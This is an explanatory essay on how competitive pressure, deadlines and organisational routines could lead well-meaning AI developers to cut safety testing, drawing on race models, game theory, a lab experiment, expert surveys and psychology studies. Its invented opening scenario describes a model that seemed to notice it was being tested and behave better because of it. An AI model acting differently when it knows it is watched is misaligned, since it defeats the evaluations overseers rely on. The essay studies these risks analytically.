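# How Ordinary Pressure on Well-Meaning People Could Make AI Development Dangerous

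## What does the argument claim?

The social dynamics argument holds that ordinary pressures on well-meaning people can lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI) to outcomes that nobody taking part wants. These pressures are familiar from other industries and include competition, deadlines, budgets and the approval procedures of large companies. No single text sets out the whole argument. Its parts come from an essay on competition, from political scientists who study technological risk and from AI safety researchers, and these writers do not all rely on the same parts.

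The argument concerns situations like this invented one. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, has finished pretraining a new model. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns by predicting vast amounts of text and other data. Most of the remaining work is safety evaluation, which is testing meant to find out whether a model can do dangerous things or tends to do them. In a handful of test runs, the model seems to have noticed that it was being tested and to have behaved better because of it. The safety team asks for four more weeks, but the sales staff expect a rival to launch a comparable model in two weeks.

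Suppose conscientious people at an AI company are meeting to decide whether to delay a model's release because of an odd result. The head of safety doesn't know whether the result is dangerous but says four weeks would probably settle it. The chief executive believes that the rival tests less carefully, that customers who leave will not come back, and that a company without customers cannot pay for safety research. The product lead's team has worked weekends to meet a date the board approved months ago. The model has passed the tests required by the company's release rules. They agree to wait one extra week and to watch the model closely after release. The rival's staff are holding much the same meeting, because they have heard that this company is about to launch.

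The odd result may have meant nothing, but the developer still releases the model with less testing than anyone involved in the decision would have chosen if there had been no rival.

Written out as premises, the argument goes:

1. Most of the people who build and direct advanced AI want a safe outcome.
2. Competition, short time and institutional rules limit what each of them can do to bring it about.
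3. Under those limits, the participants end up less cautious than each would freely choose to be.
4. With very capable AI, reduced caution can cause a catastrophe.

If all four hold, AI development can arrive at a catastrophe that none of its participants wanted.

The motives of people in AI companies are an empirical question, but a difficult one, because motives are hard to observe and a company has reason to profess good ones whether or not its people have them. Whether rivals and deadlines constrain those people is also an empirical question, and it is easier to check because launch dates, staffing and the handling of bad test results provide evidence.

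The step from constraint to too little caution rests mainly on a theoretical idea, the collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice produces a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Grey and Segerie (2025) describe the mechanism in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety. One company cuts its safety testing to ship sooner, which improves its expected market position and worsens its competitors', so they cut theirs too. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their places in the race stay about the same. Researchers use formal race models to try to determine whether real developers face payoffs like these. The premise also depends on an empirical question that nobody can observe the answer to directly, which is how careful each company would be without the pressure.

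The premise about catastrophe is the most theoretical of the four. No AI catastrophe on the scale in question has happened, so support for the premise comes mainly from reasoning about what very capable systems could do. That reasoning relies largely on two ideas, misalignment and recursive self-improvement. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues outcomes that conflict with human values or its developers' intentions. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. This could leave people less time to notice a mistake before the next generation of models inherits it. Someone who finds both ideas far-fetched can accept all of the argument's claims about pressure and conclude only that AI products will be worse than they could be.

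The conclusion is also only about what can happen. The premises include no probabilities, so two people could accept all of them while one puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and the other at one in three.

### Misuse, accident and recklessness

Deliberate misuse requires someone who wants to cause harm, or at least to do something unethical, and uses AI to do it. The people in the invented meeting don't want that. A purely technical accident can happen without any social pressure. Grey and Segerie describe one at OpenAI, where researchers training a version of the language model GPT-2 accidentally flipped the sign on the quantity that the training was supposed to maximise. The model learned to write fluent and maximally offensive text while the researchers were asleep, and they found out when the run had finished. The bug would have had the same effect if there had been only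 one AI company and no deadlines.

Recklessness is harder to separate from the argument. Grey and Segerie use the heading "indifference" for companies that know their product does harm and keep selling it. Their examples include the tobacco companies, whose own research linked cigarettes to cancer, and Ford, which calculated that lawsuits over the Pinto's exploding fuel tank would cost less than a recall. The social dynamics argument is about people who would gladly pay for the recall if they could be sure that their competitors would do the same. But in the same chapter, Grey and Segerie name competitive pressure as a reason why an AI developer might discover a risk and release the system anyway. Competitive pressure here means the money, influence or technical lead that a developer expects to lose if it is more cautious than its rivals. A pressured company and an indifferent one therefore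 look alike on launch day. If the pressure lifted, the pressured company should slow down, while the indifferent one would have no reason to.

The argument so far concerns how a danger arises and leaves open what exactly goes wrong. The weeks of testing that the invented company skipped might have revealed a misaligned model, safeguards that a determined criminal could get around, or weak security around the model. Grey and Segerie accordingly list race dynamics, accidents, indifference and collective action problems as "risk amplifiers", which are separate from their main categories of risk and make each of them worse. Racing lets powerful capabilities reach bad actors before security measures are ready, cuts the time for research on misalignment, and puts AI into critical infrastructure before society has adapted. Their example of the last effect is algorithmic trading, which spread through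 financial markets before there were adequate circuit breakers and contributed to flash crashes.

A terrorist attack could count as misuse and also fit the social dynamics argument, if the attacker used a model that its developer had rushed to release. The argument is so broad that almost any failure will fit it in hindsight, since almost every company has rivals and deadlines. A case supports the argument only if there is evidence that the pressure changed what people did.

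### How the framing developed

The general idea is much older than the worry about AI, but many AI researchers know the version in Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). It describes what he calls multipolar traps, competitions where anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something everyone values, so that eventually everyone sacrifices it and nobody is ahead. Alexander names the process after Moloch, an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. In one of his examples, even a researcher who wants better science will get duller results than her colleagues if she alone adopts a sounder statistical method, so she waits for them to adopt it, and they wait too.

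*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to the essay, objects that it is too pessimistic because it seems to assume people are 100% selfish. The reply suggests that if they are only 95% selfish, niceness can win. This is a fair challenge to the essay, but it fits AI developers less well, since the social dynamics argument already assumes they have good intentions. The reply does show that a little goodwill can achieve a lot when acting on it risks little. The researcher with the sounder method risks a few publications. A frontier developer that waits four weeks may risk much more, though how much more is a factual question.

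*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for applying this to AI policy. At the time, discussions of AI risk mostly sorted harms into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, argued that these categories focus attention on the last step before a harm, the person who abused the system or the system that malfunctioned, when the causal chain is often much longer. They added the category of structural risk, which arises from the incentives and circumstances around a technology rather than from one person's malice or one machine's fault. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways worked as designed, but on one prominent and still disputed reading, their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped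 to bring on a war that was largely the result of defensive choices.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the perspectives by asking what would have had to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, the answer is a malicious individual's motives or access, and for accidents it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. The structural perspective rests on the assumption that in many situations changing any one agent would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. AI can alter the situation facing even leaders they describe as "well-intentioned and competent". For instance, it can make nuclear forces easier to find and so tempt frightened states to strike early. Existing incentives can also shape how people build and deploy AI, and this second influence matters most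 for the argument here.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The case is good evidence that career and market worries can affect even a single engineering decision. It is weaker evidence that no individual could have changed the outcome, because somebody turned the brake off, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves allow that more or better engineers might have helped.

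People still disagree about what the word "structural" implies. In a discussion under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that "accident" can carry blame, as it does for Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Others in the discussion wanted to allow for negligence, which is unintended but still somebody's fault. The test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose concerns what would have lowered the risk, rather than who deserves blame, and the social dynamics argument depends only on the first question.

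In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch turned the framing into stories of catastrophe, which he called multipolar failures because they involve many companies and AI systems with no single one in charge. In the best known, the "Production Web", which Grey and Segerie retell, companies automate one department at a time because each step is more efficient, until the economy runs without people and eventually against their interests. Critch calls the underlying pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that keeps heading the same way whichever agents carry it out. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, treats this idea and structural risk as nearly identical. It also warns that if "structural risk" means any risk in which structural causes are especially important, the category will have vague boundaries.

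By 2023, general surveys of the field routinely covered the idea. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the subject into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They describe the AI race much as the social dynamics argument does, as competitive pressures that could drive people to deploy AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest". Organisational risks cover what can go wrong inside a developer, such as a weak safety culture, too little investment in safety research, or managers who suppress internal concerns, with Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle as precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues class the race as a structural cause and organisational failure as an accidental one, while the social dynamics argument combines the two. In the invented meeting, the rival's launch date creates the pressure,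 but the list of required tests and the date the board had approved strongly influence how the company gives way.

### How common the view is now

The best recent measure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from a taxonomy based on 74 earlier frameworks. "Competitive dynamics" is one of the 24, which suggests how standard the idea has become.

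For each risk they claimed to know about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments continue as they are, competitive dynamics had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Its mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was 16.6% (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with 21.5% and 21.0% for the other two risks.

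The experts also rated the risks in a world where organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. In that scenario, the figure for competitive dynamics dropped to 7%, and the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each dropped to 12%. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting values have more room to fall, but that would not obviously explain this pattern, since competitive dynamics started lower and fell about as far. Many of these experts seem to consider racing dangerous but fairly fixable, although the survey did not ask about specific remedies.

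The numbers are only a loose guide, for several reasons. Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who specialise in a danger may well be more worried about it than others. Just nine of those who reported their employer worked at a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. When the whole panel picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks led that list with 26.8%.

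A further problem applies only to the social dynamics argument. The definition shown to the experts describes developers or states that race for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems, but it doesn't specify whether they mean well. An expert who thinks AI executives are simply greedy could therefore give it the same high score as one who thinks they are trapped. The written comments reflect both views. One expert expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when the firms knew internally that outsized harm was probable, and compared this to the past conduct of car and chemical companies. That behaviour is closer to indifference than to good intentions under strain. Another expert raised their scores after colleagues' comments persuaded them that cut corners, pressure to deploy and unwise steps towards recursive self-improvement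 could lead to quite severe scenarios.

A third expert thought there were "very easy things" the industry could do to cool the race, because no developer wants to cause AI's equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. For example, developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and police one another through it. The expert was less certain about competition between countries.

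## How can developers who all prefer caution end up racing?

In the invented meeting, everyone would have liked four more weeks of testing, but the company took one. To tell whether the people there were trapped or simply decided badly, we need to know what each company stood to gain or lose from each combination of choices. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides a way to write down those gains and losses. It can show how much depends on what real developers want, though it can't establish what they want.

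### Two games

Suppose two frontier developers each choose between being cautious and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented numbers that measure how good each outcome is for a developer by its own standards, including both its profits and its concern for safety.

| The company's choice | Payoff if the rival is cautious | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
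| Prisoner's dilemma: be cautious | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: be cautious | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company with a cautious rival gets 4 points by racing and 3 by being cautious. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Racing is one point better in both cases, so the company doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been cautious.

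Learning more about each other doesn't help these companies, because racing scores exactly one point more than caution whether a company puts the chance of a cautious rival at 10% or at 90%. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine of more than one point for racing. The prospect of meeting again can also make caution the better choice. Suppose the companies play many rounds, and each is cautious until the other races, then races in every round after that. A company that races first gains one point in that round and loses one point in every later round, so racing first stops being worthwhile once each round has a better than even chance of being followed by another.

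The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, though any of them could catch a hare alone. Its payoffs differ from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the 3 and the 4 are swapped. If a company's rival is cautious, caution is now the better choice, but if the rival races, racing is still better. Let p be the chance that the rival is cautious. On average, caution is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so caution is better whenever p is above one half.

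Each company's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other. At p = 0.4, caution is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so the company races. At p = 0.6, caution is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so it chooses caution. An outside inspection that raised each company's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 would end the race without changing what anybody wants. A rumour can just as easily lower the estimate and start a race. In the invented example, each company had heard that the other was about to launch, and in an assurance game that could be enough to make two careful companies race.

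Whether AI developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they would do if they were sure that their rivals were being careful. In the social dynamics argument, developers mean well, which seems to favour the assurance game. But a well-meaning chief executive may believe that the world would be better off with her company in front, in which case she may most prefer to race while her rivals are careful. The game could also vary with the decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, another name for assurance games, and the same company could easily be in both.

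### A race with adjustable safety

Real developers decide how much testing to do, rather than whether to be cautious at all, and they usually have some idea of how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both features in a model of several teams competing to create the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's AI matters. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

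Precautions lower a team's score, so a careless team can beat a more capable one. A team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.8 scores 0.2, while a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.1 scores 0.5 and wins, with a 90% chance of disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team could have a high e without hating its rival, because it expects the rival to use the technology badly.

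In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, let d be the leader's advantage in capability and s the leader's safety level. Armstrong and colleagues state the resulting safety level with little explanation, but the reasoning is short.

1. To win, the second team must make up the gap by going just below s − d in safety. Its expected payoff is then about s − d.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
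3. It therefore prefers to undercut the leader when s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s being greater than d/e.
4. The safest level at which the leader can stay in front is d/e. If that comes to more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, and winning at that level is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the second team has no reason to cut safety that far. At e = 1, the leader's safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe with the same lead.

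The teams could get there gradually. If both start at a safety level of 1, which is completely safe, the second team can take the lead by dropping to 0.79. The leader can regain it by dropping to 0.98, which seems a trivial concession. They go on like this until the leader is at 0.4. The threat of losing to a careless rival is enough to make the leader cut safety. The more capable team still wins, as it would have if both had stayed at 1, so the contest has only added risk.

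Armstrong and colleagues then average over random leads, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more in comparison with cutting corners. They compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), they know only their own, or they know everyone's. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

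| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make things worse. When everyone's capability is known, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams drawn at random. More teams can make things safer when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. With e = 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

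The more surprising finding is that ignorance of capabilities is always the safest of the three situations, while the order of the other two depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. Information helped in the assurance game because it was about a rival's caution, and knowing that a rival is careful makes it safer to be careful. Here the information is about capabilities, and knowing that a rival is close behind makes it tempting to cut corners. Frontier developers publish their models' test scores and say much less about how they make safety decisions, which in this model is the wrong way round. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust.

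The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure d, the lead as a share of all the time a team could save by dropping its precautions. If skipping all safety work would save three months, a d of 0.2 is a lead of about 18 days. If it would save only two weeks, a team 18 days ahead could take every precaution and still finish first. So a lot depends on how much time safety work really takes, which is a practical question outside the model.

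### A race in the laboratory

These models describe players who calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how ordinary people behave. The study recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, half were women, and 44% were South African.

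Each participant played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both companies chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose Unsafe, it got 2.4 and its rival got 0.6. Players could see each other's previous choices, earnings, risk and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie the players split the prize.

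At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Players who lost the race did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

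Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

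They added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation) and only just significant in the sample used for the main analysis. The groups also played at different times and differed in makeup, with South Africans accounting for 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The effect of maximum risk is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

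In exploratory analyses, which the researchers hadn't planned in advance, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe, depending on the regression. For someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that raises the probability to about 65% to 70%. However, the link was weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the odds rose by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Some of the link in the other regressions may therefore come from pairs in which both players already liked to race.

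The effect of falling behind, which the title names, is even less robust. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the regression left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with players who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, but all these factors together explain only a small part of players' choices. People probably match a rival's risk-taking, but the evidence that they take risks because they have fallen behind is much weaker.

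Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. At 10%, racing was therefore the better plan for both players, and there was no collective action problem. At 60% and 90%, the race would be an assurance game if players had to pick one option and stick to it. But they could switch, and, unlike in most real markets, a single Unsafe round against a player who always chose Safe was enough to win the whole prize by half a step. In a nine-round race in the 60% group, that one round carried a setback risk of only about 7%.

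Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show that competition made anyone less careful than they would otherwise have been. This is the largest gap between the experiment and the social dynamics argument. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge it, and also that the setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas a real safety failure can harm rivals and the public. Participants had no customers, regulators or reputation to think about, and they couldn't talk to each other. An executive facing a possible catastrophe might be more careful than someone playing for £2, or might be under far more pressure. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, so it doesn't show how executives would behave either.

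### When safety pays

Companies in most industries face rivals and deadlines, but most don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Drug companies, for instance, put their products through long trials even though they have good reason to get to market early. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, discuss why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They think the most plausible explanation is that markets, liability law and regulation make companies in industries older than AI pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people find acceptable.

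In the favourable case, customers know how safe a product is and pay less for a dangerous one. Accidents damage the seller's reputation, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines or keep unsafe products off the market. If companies and customers had perfect information and markets worked well, companies would invest about as much in safety as society would want. Askell and colleagues give several reasons why AI may fall short of this:

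- Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI model is, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a bad way to find out about irreversible harm.
- Developers and regulators have trouble measuring the risks too. An overconfident company may invest too little in safety without meaning to.
- Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment hurts defendants rather than the courts that use it.
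- A company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may do little to discourage the very worst outcomes.
- Regulation requires technical knowledge that governments may lack, and AI companies can move abroad fairly easily.
- If one system suddenly puts its developer years ahead, the reactions of customers and courts may come too late to matter.

Rapid progress also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that expect to deal with each other many times have a reason to build trust early and to fear retaliation. They have much less reason to do either if the next system might decide who wins.

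To work out what favours cooperation, Askell and colleagues use a general version of the two games. Let a be the payoff when both companies are cautious, b the payoff for being cautious alone, c for racing alone, and d for both racing (here d is a payoff and no longer a lead). Let p again be the chance that the rival is cautious. Caution is the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c + (1 − p) × d.

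Each term gives one thing that might be changed:

| Factor | What has to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raise p | Outsiders can check a rival's safety work |
| Shared upside | Raise a | Customers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | Raise b | A careful company loses less if its rival races |
| Low advantage | Lower c | Courts or regulators penalise a company that races ahead |
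| Shared downside | Lower d | Everyone understands how bad a general race would be |

In the assurance game above, caution required p to be over one half. If the cautious company's payoff against a racing rival were 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because some customers stayed loyal, a p of just over one third would be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty that cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 would turn it into an assurance game with a threshold of one half. Trust would then make a difference, which it didn't before, though two companies that distrusted each other would still race. So changing the rules and building trust are partly complementary, because in the prisoner's dilemma the rules may have to change before trust can work.

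*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea of low advantage to treaties. It treats an agreement between two states as more stable when breaking it would do less to improve a state's chance of winning the race. How quickly others would notice and respond to a violation may therefore matter as much as goodwill between the states.

The factors also affect one another. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has more reason to trust it back, and distrust is reciprocated in the same way. This is one reason Askell and colleagues worry about describing companies as pure profit-seekers. They assume this in most of their analysis as a kind of worst case, but they don't find it plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it come true. They also don't rely on goodwill alone. In their examples of industry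 self-regulation, the nuclear power industry's own inspection body has a better record than the chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they admit this may be wrong. Latecomers can copy a leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to become clear, and some business scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that holds for AI, a developer loses little by waiting, and the pressure to cut back on safety is weak. The race may also have no finish line, with companies just trying to stay ahead. The pressure would then be strongest when they are close together and would fade if one pulled far in front.

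### Does AI have the payoffs of an arms race?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts raised a more basic objection in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people who expected someone to build a catastrophically dangerous machine often tried to build a safer one first, and gave too little thought to preventing such machines altogether. In 2023 she argued in TIME that the comparison with an arms race can be wrong even from a selfish point of view. One side can win a classic arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so hurrying could be against a developer's own interests. She describes a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person worries that Bob will sprint, and thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

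Her point is easy to check with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a catastrophe leaves both companies with 0 and can happen only if at least one of them races. Each pair of numbers below gives the average payoff for caution, then for racing.

| Chance of catastrophe | If the rival is cautious | If the rival races | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% with one racer, 20% with two | 3 or 3.6 | 0.9 or 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
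| 30% with one racer, 50% with two | 3 or 2.8 | 0.7 or 1.0 | Assurance game |
| 30% with one racer, 70% with two | 3 or 2.8 | 0.7 or 0.6 | Caution is always better |

The commercial rewards are the same in all three rows. As the risk rises, the dilemma becomes an assurance game and then disappears. As Grace says in TIME, the game depends on facts such as how much safety a slower pace buys, how much the danger rises when another party speeds up, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She also thinks talk of a race suits some people better than others. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most of the public, but it might matter a great deal to researchers and investors hoping for fame and fortune. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments and argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

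Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the fact that companies are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. She compares them to chess champions who play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which does not make it a chess tournament. Her title comes from another image, in which several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the supposed race both to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless.

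Defenders of the race model can answer that developers may still race even if a catastrophe would mean total loss. Armstrong and colleagues also give every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster, yet the leading team still runs a 60% or 80% risk. Only the winner's AI matters in their model, so a team that stays careful and loses doesn't make anyone safer. In the last row of the table above, by contrast, one company's restraint cuts the risk from 70% to 30% even though its rival races. The disagreement depends largely on whether restraint by one developer makes a catastrophe less likely or merely changes who would cause it. That probably varies with the type of danger. If each rushed model could cause a catastrophe, building a second one adds to the risk, but if the first one built would determine the outcome, staying out of the race would help very little.

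Another answer is that relative position matters more than safety, at least between countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. If one state pauses for safety while the other continues, the state that paused becomes less secure by definition, so both cut safety to the minimum. This is a weak reply to Grace because the formula has no term for catastrophe, and so assumes the point in dispute. The paper argues more convincingly that being overtaken is an immediate danger while misalignment lies in the future, and that governments may give more weight to the nearer danger.

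An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and says that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this would be enmity above 1, which the model excludes. A government might conceivably think this way about a hostile power. It is hard to believe that a company would think this way when a rival is about to release a better model, since the company could lose a lot of money and still survive to try again.

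I think the best reply is that people act on the risks they think they face. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe from racing alone at 10% will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true figure is. Grace could accept this and say the developer is mistaken, in which case the remedy would be better evidence about the risk instead of a treaty. But her argument is less reassuring for a more worried developer competing with an unworried one. If the worried developer thinks one racer means a 30% chance of catastrophe, and knows its rival will race regardless, its best choice still depends on whether it expects a second racer to raise that chance to 50% or to 70%.

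## How do deadlines and routines wear down careful judgement?

The race models treat each developer as a single player that decides how careful to be. In a real organisation, how careful it is depends on many small decisions by busy people who work to schedules and often see only part of the evidence. Long before frontier AI companies existed, psychologists and sociologists were studying how such people make dangerous decisions. Much of their evidence comes from small experiments and accidents, which are hard to generalise from.

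### Hurry and helping

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson tested whether being in a hurry stops people from helping a stranger. In December 1970, students at Princeton Theological Seminary each prepared a short talk in one building and then walked next door to record it. About half were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a temple official walk past a wounded man and a Samaritan stops to help him. The others were to discuss which jobs suit seminary students.

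Before the students left, an assistant told some that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, a man working with the researchers sat slumped in a doorway. He coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

Darley and Batson tested 47 students and left out seven, four because they had become suspicious and three because of errors in the procedure. Of the remaining 40, 16 helped in some way, if only by telling someone else about the man. Among students with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who thought they were late.

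These percentages imply groups of 8, 22 and 10 students, so the famous 10% is one student. Darley and Batson mention that a random assignment error put too many students in the middle group. An exact test comparing only the two extreme groups, where five of eight students and one of ten helped, gives a p-value of about 0.04. If hurry made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about 4% of the time. If one more late student had stopped, the p-value would have been about 0.14.

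The other well-known result, that thinking about the Good Samaritan made no difference, has even weaker support. Of the students with that topic, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. The gap wasn't statistically significant, but a sample of 40 is too small to distinguish a fairly large effect from none.

Paul Bernhardt (2012) raised this on a mailing list while he was preparing a psychology lecture. Another psychologist, Jim Clark, replied that the p-value for the topic was about 0.11. Clark then made up data with averages close to the published ones and seven people in each group. In the made-up data, the topic had a clear effect on people with time to spare and almost none on the rest, as though hurry had cancelled out the effect of the parable. Made-up data can't confirm this idea, and the real averages behind it come from five students in one group and three in the other. Neither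 Bernhardt nor Clark could name a replication of the experiment.

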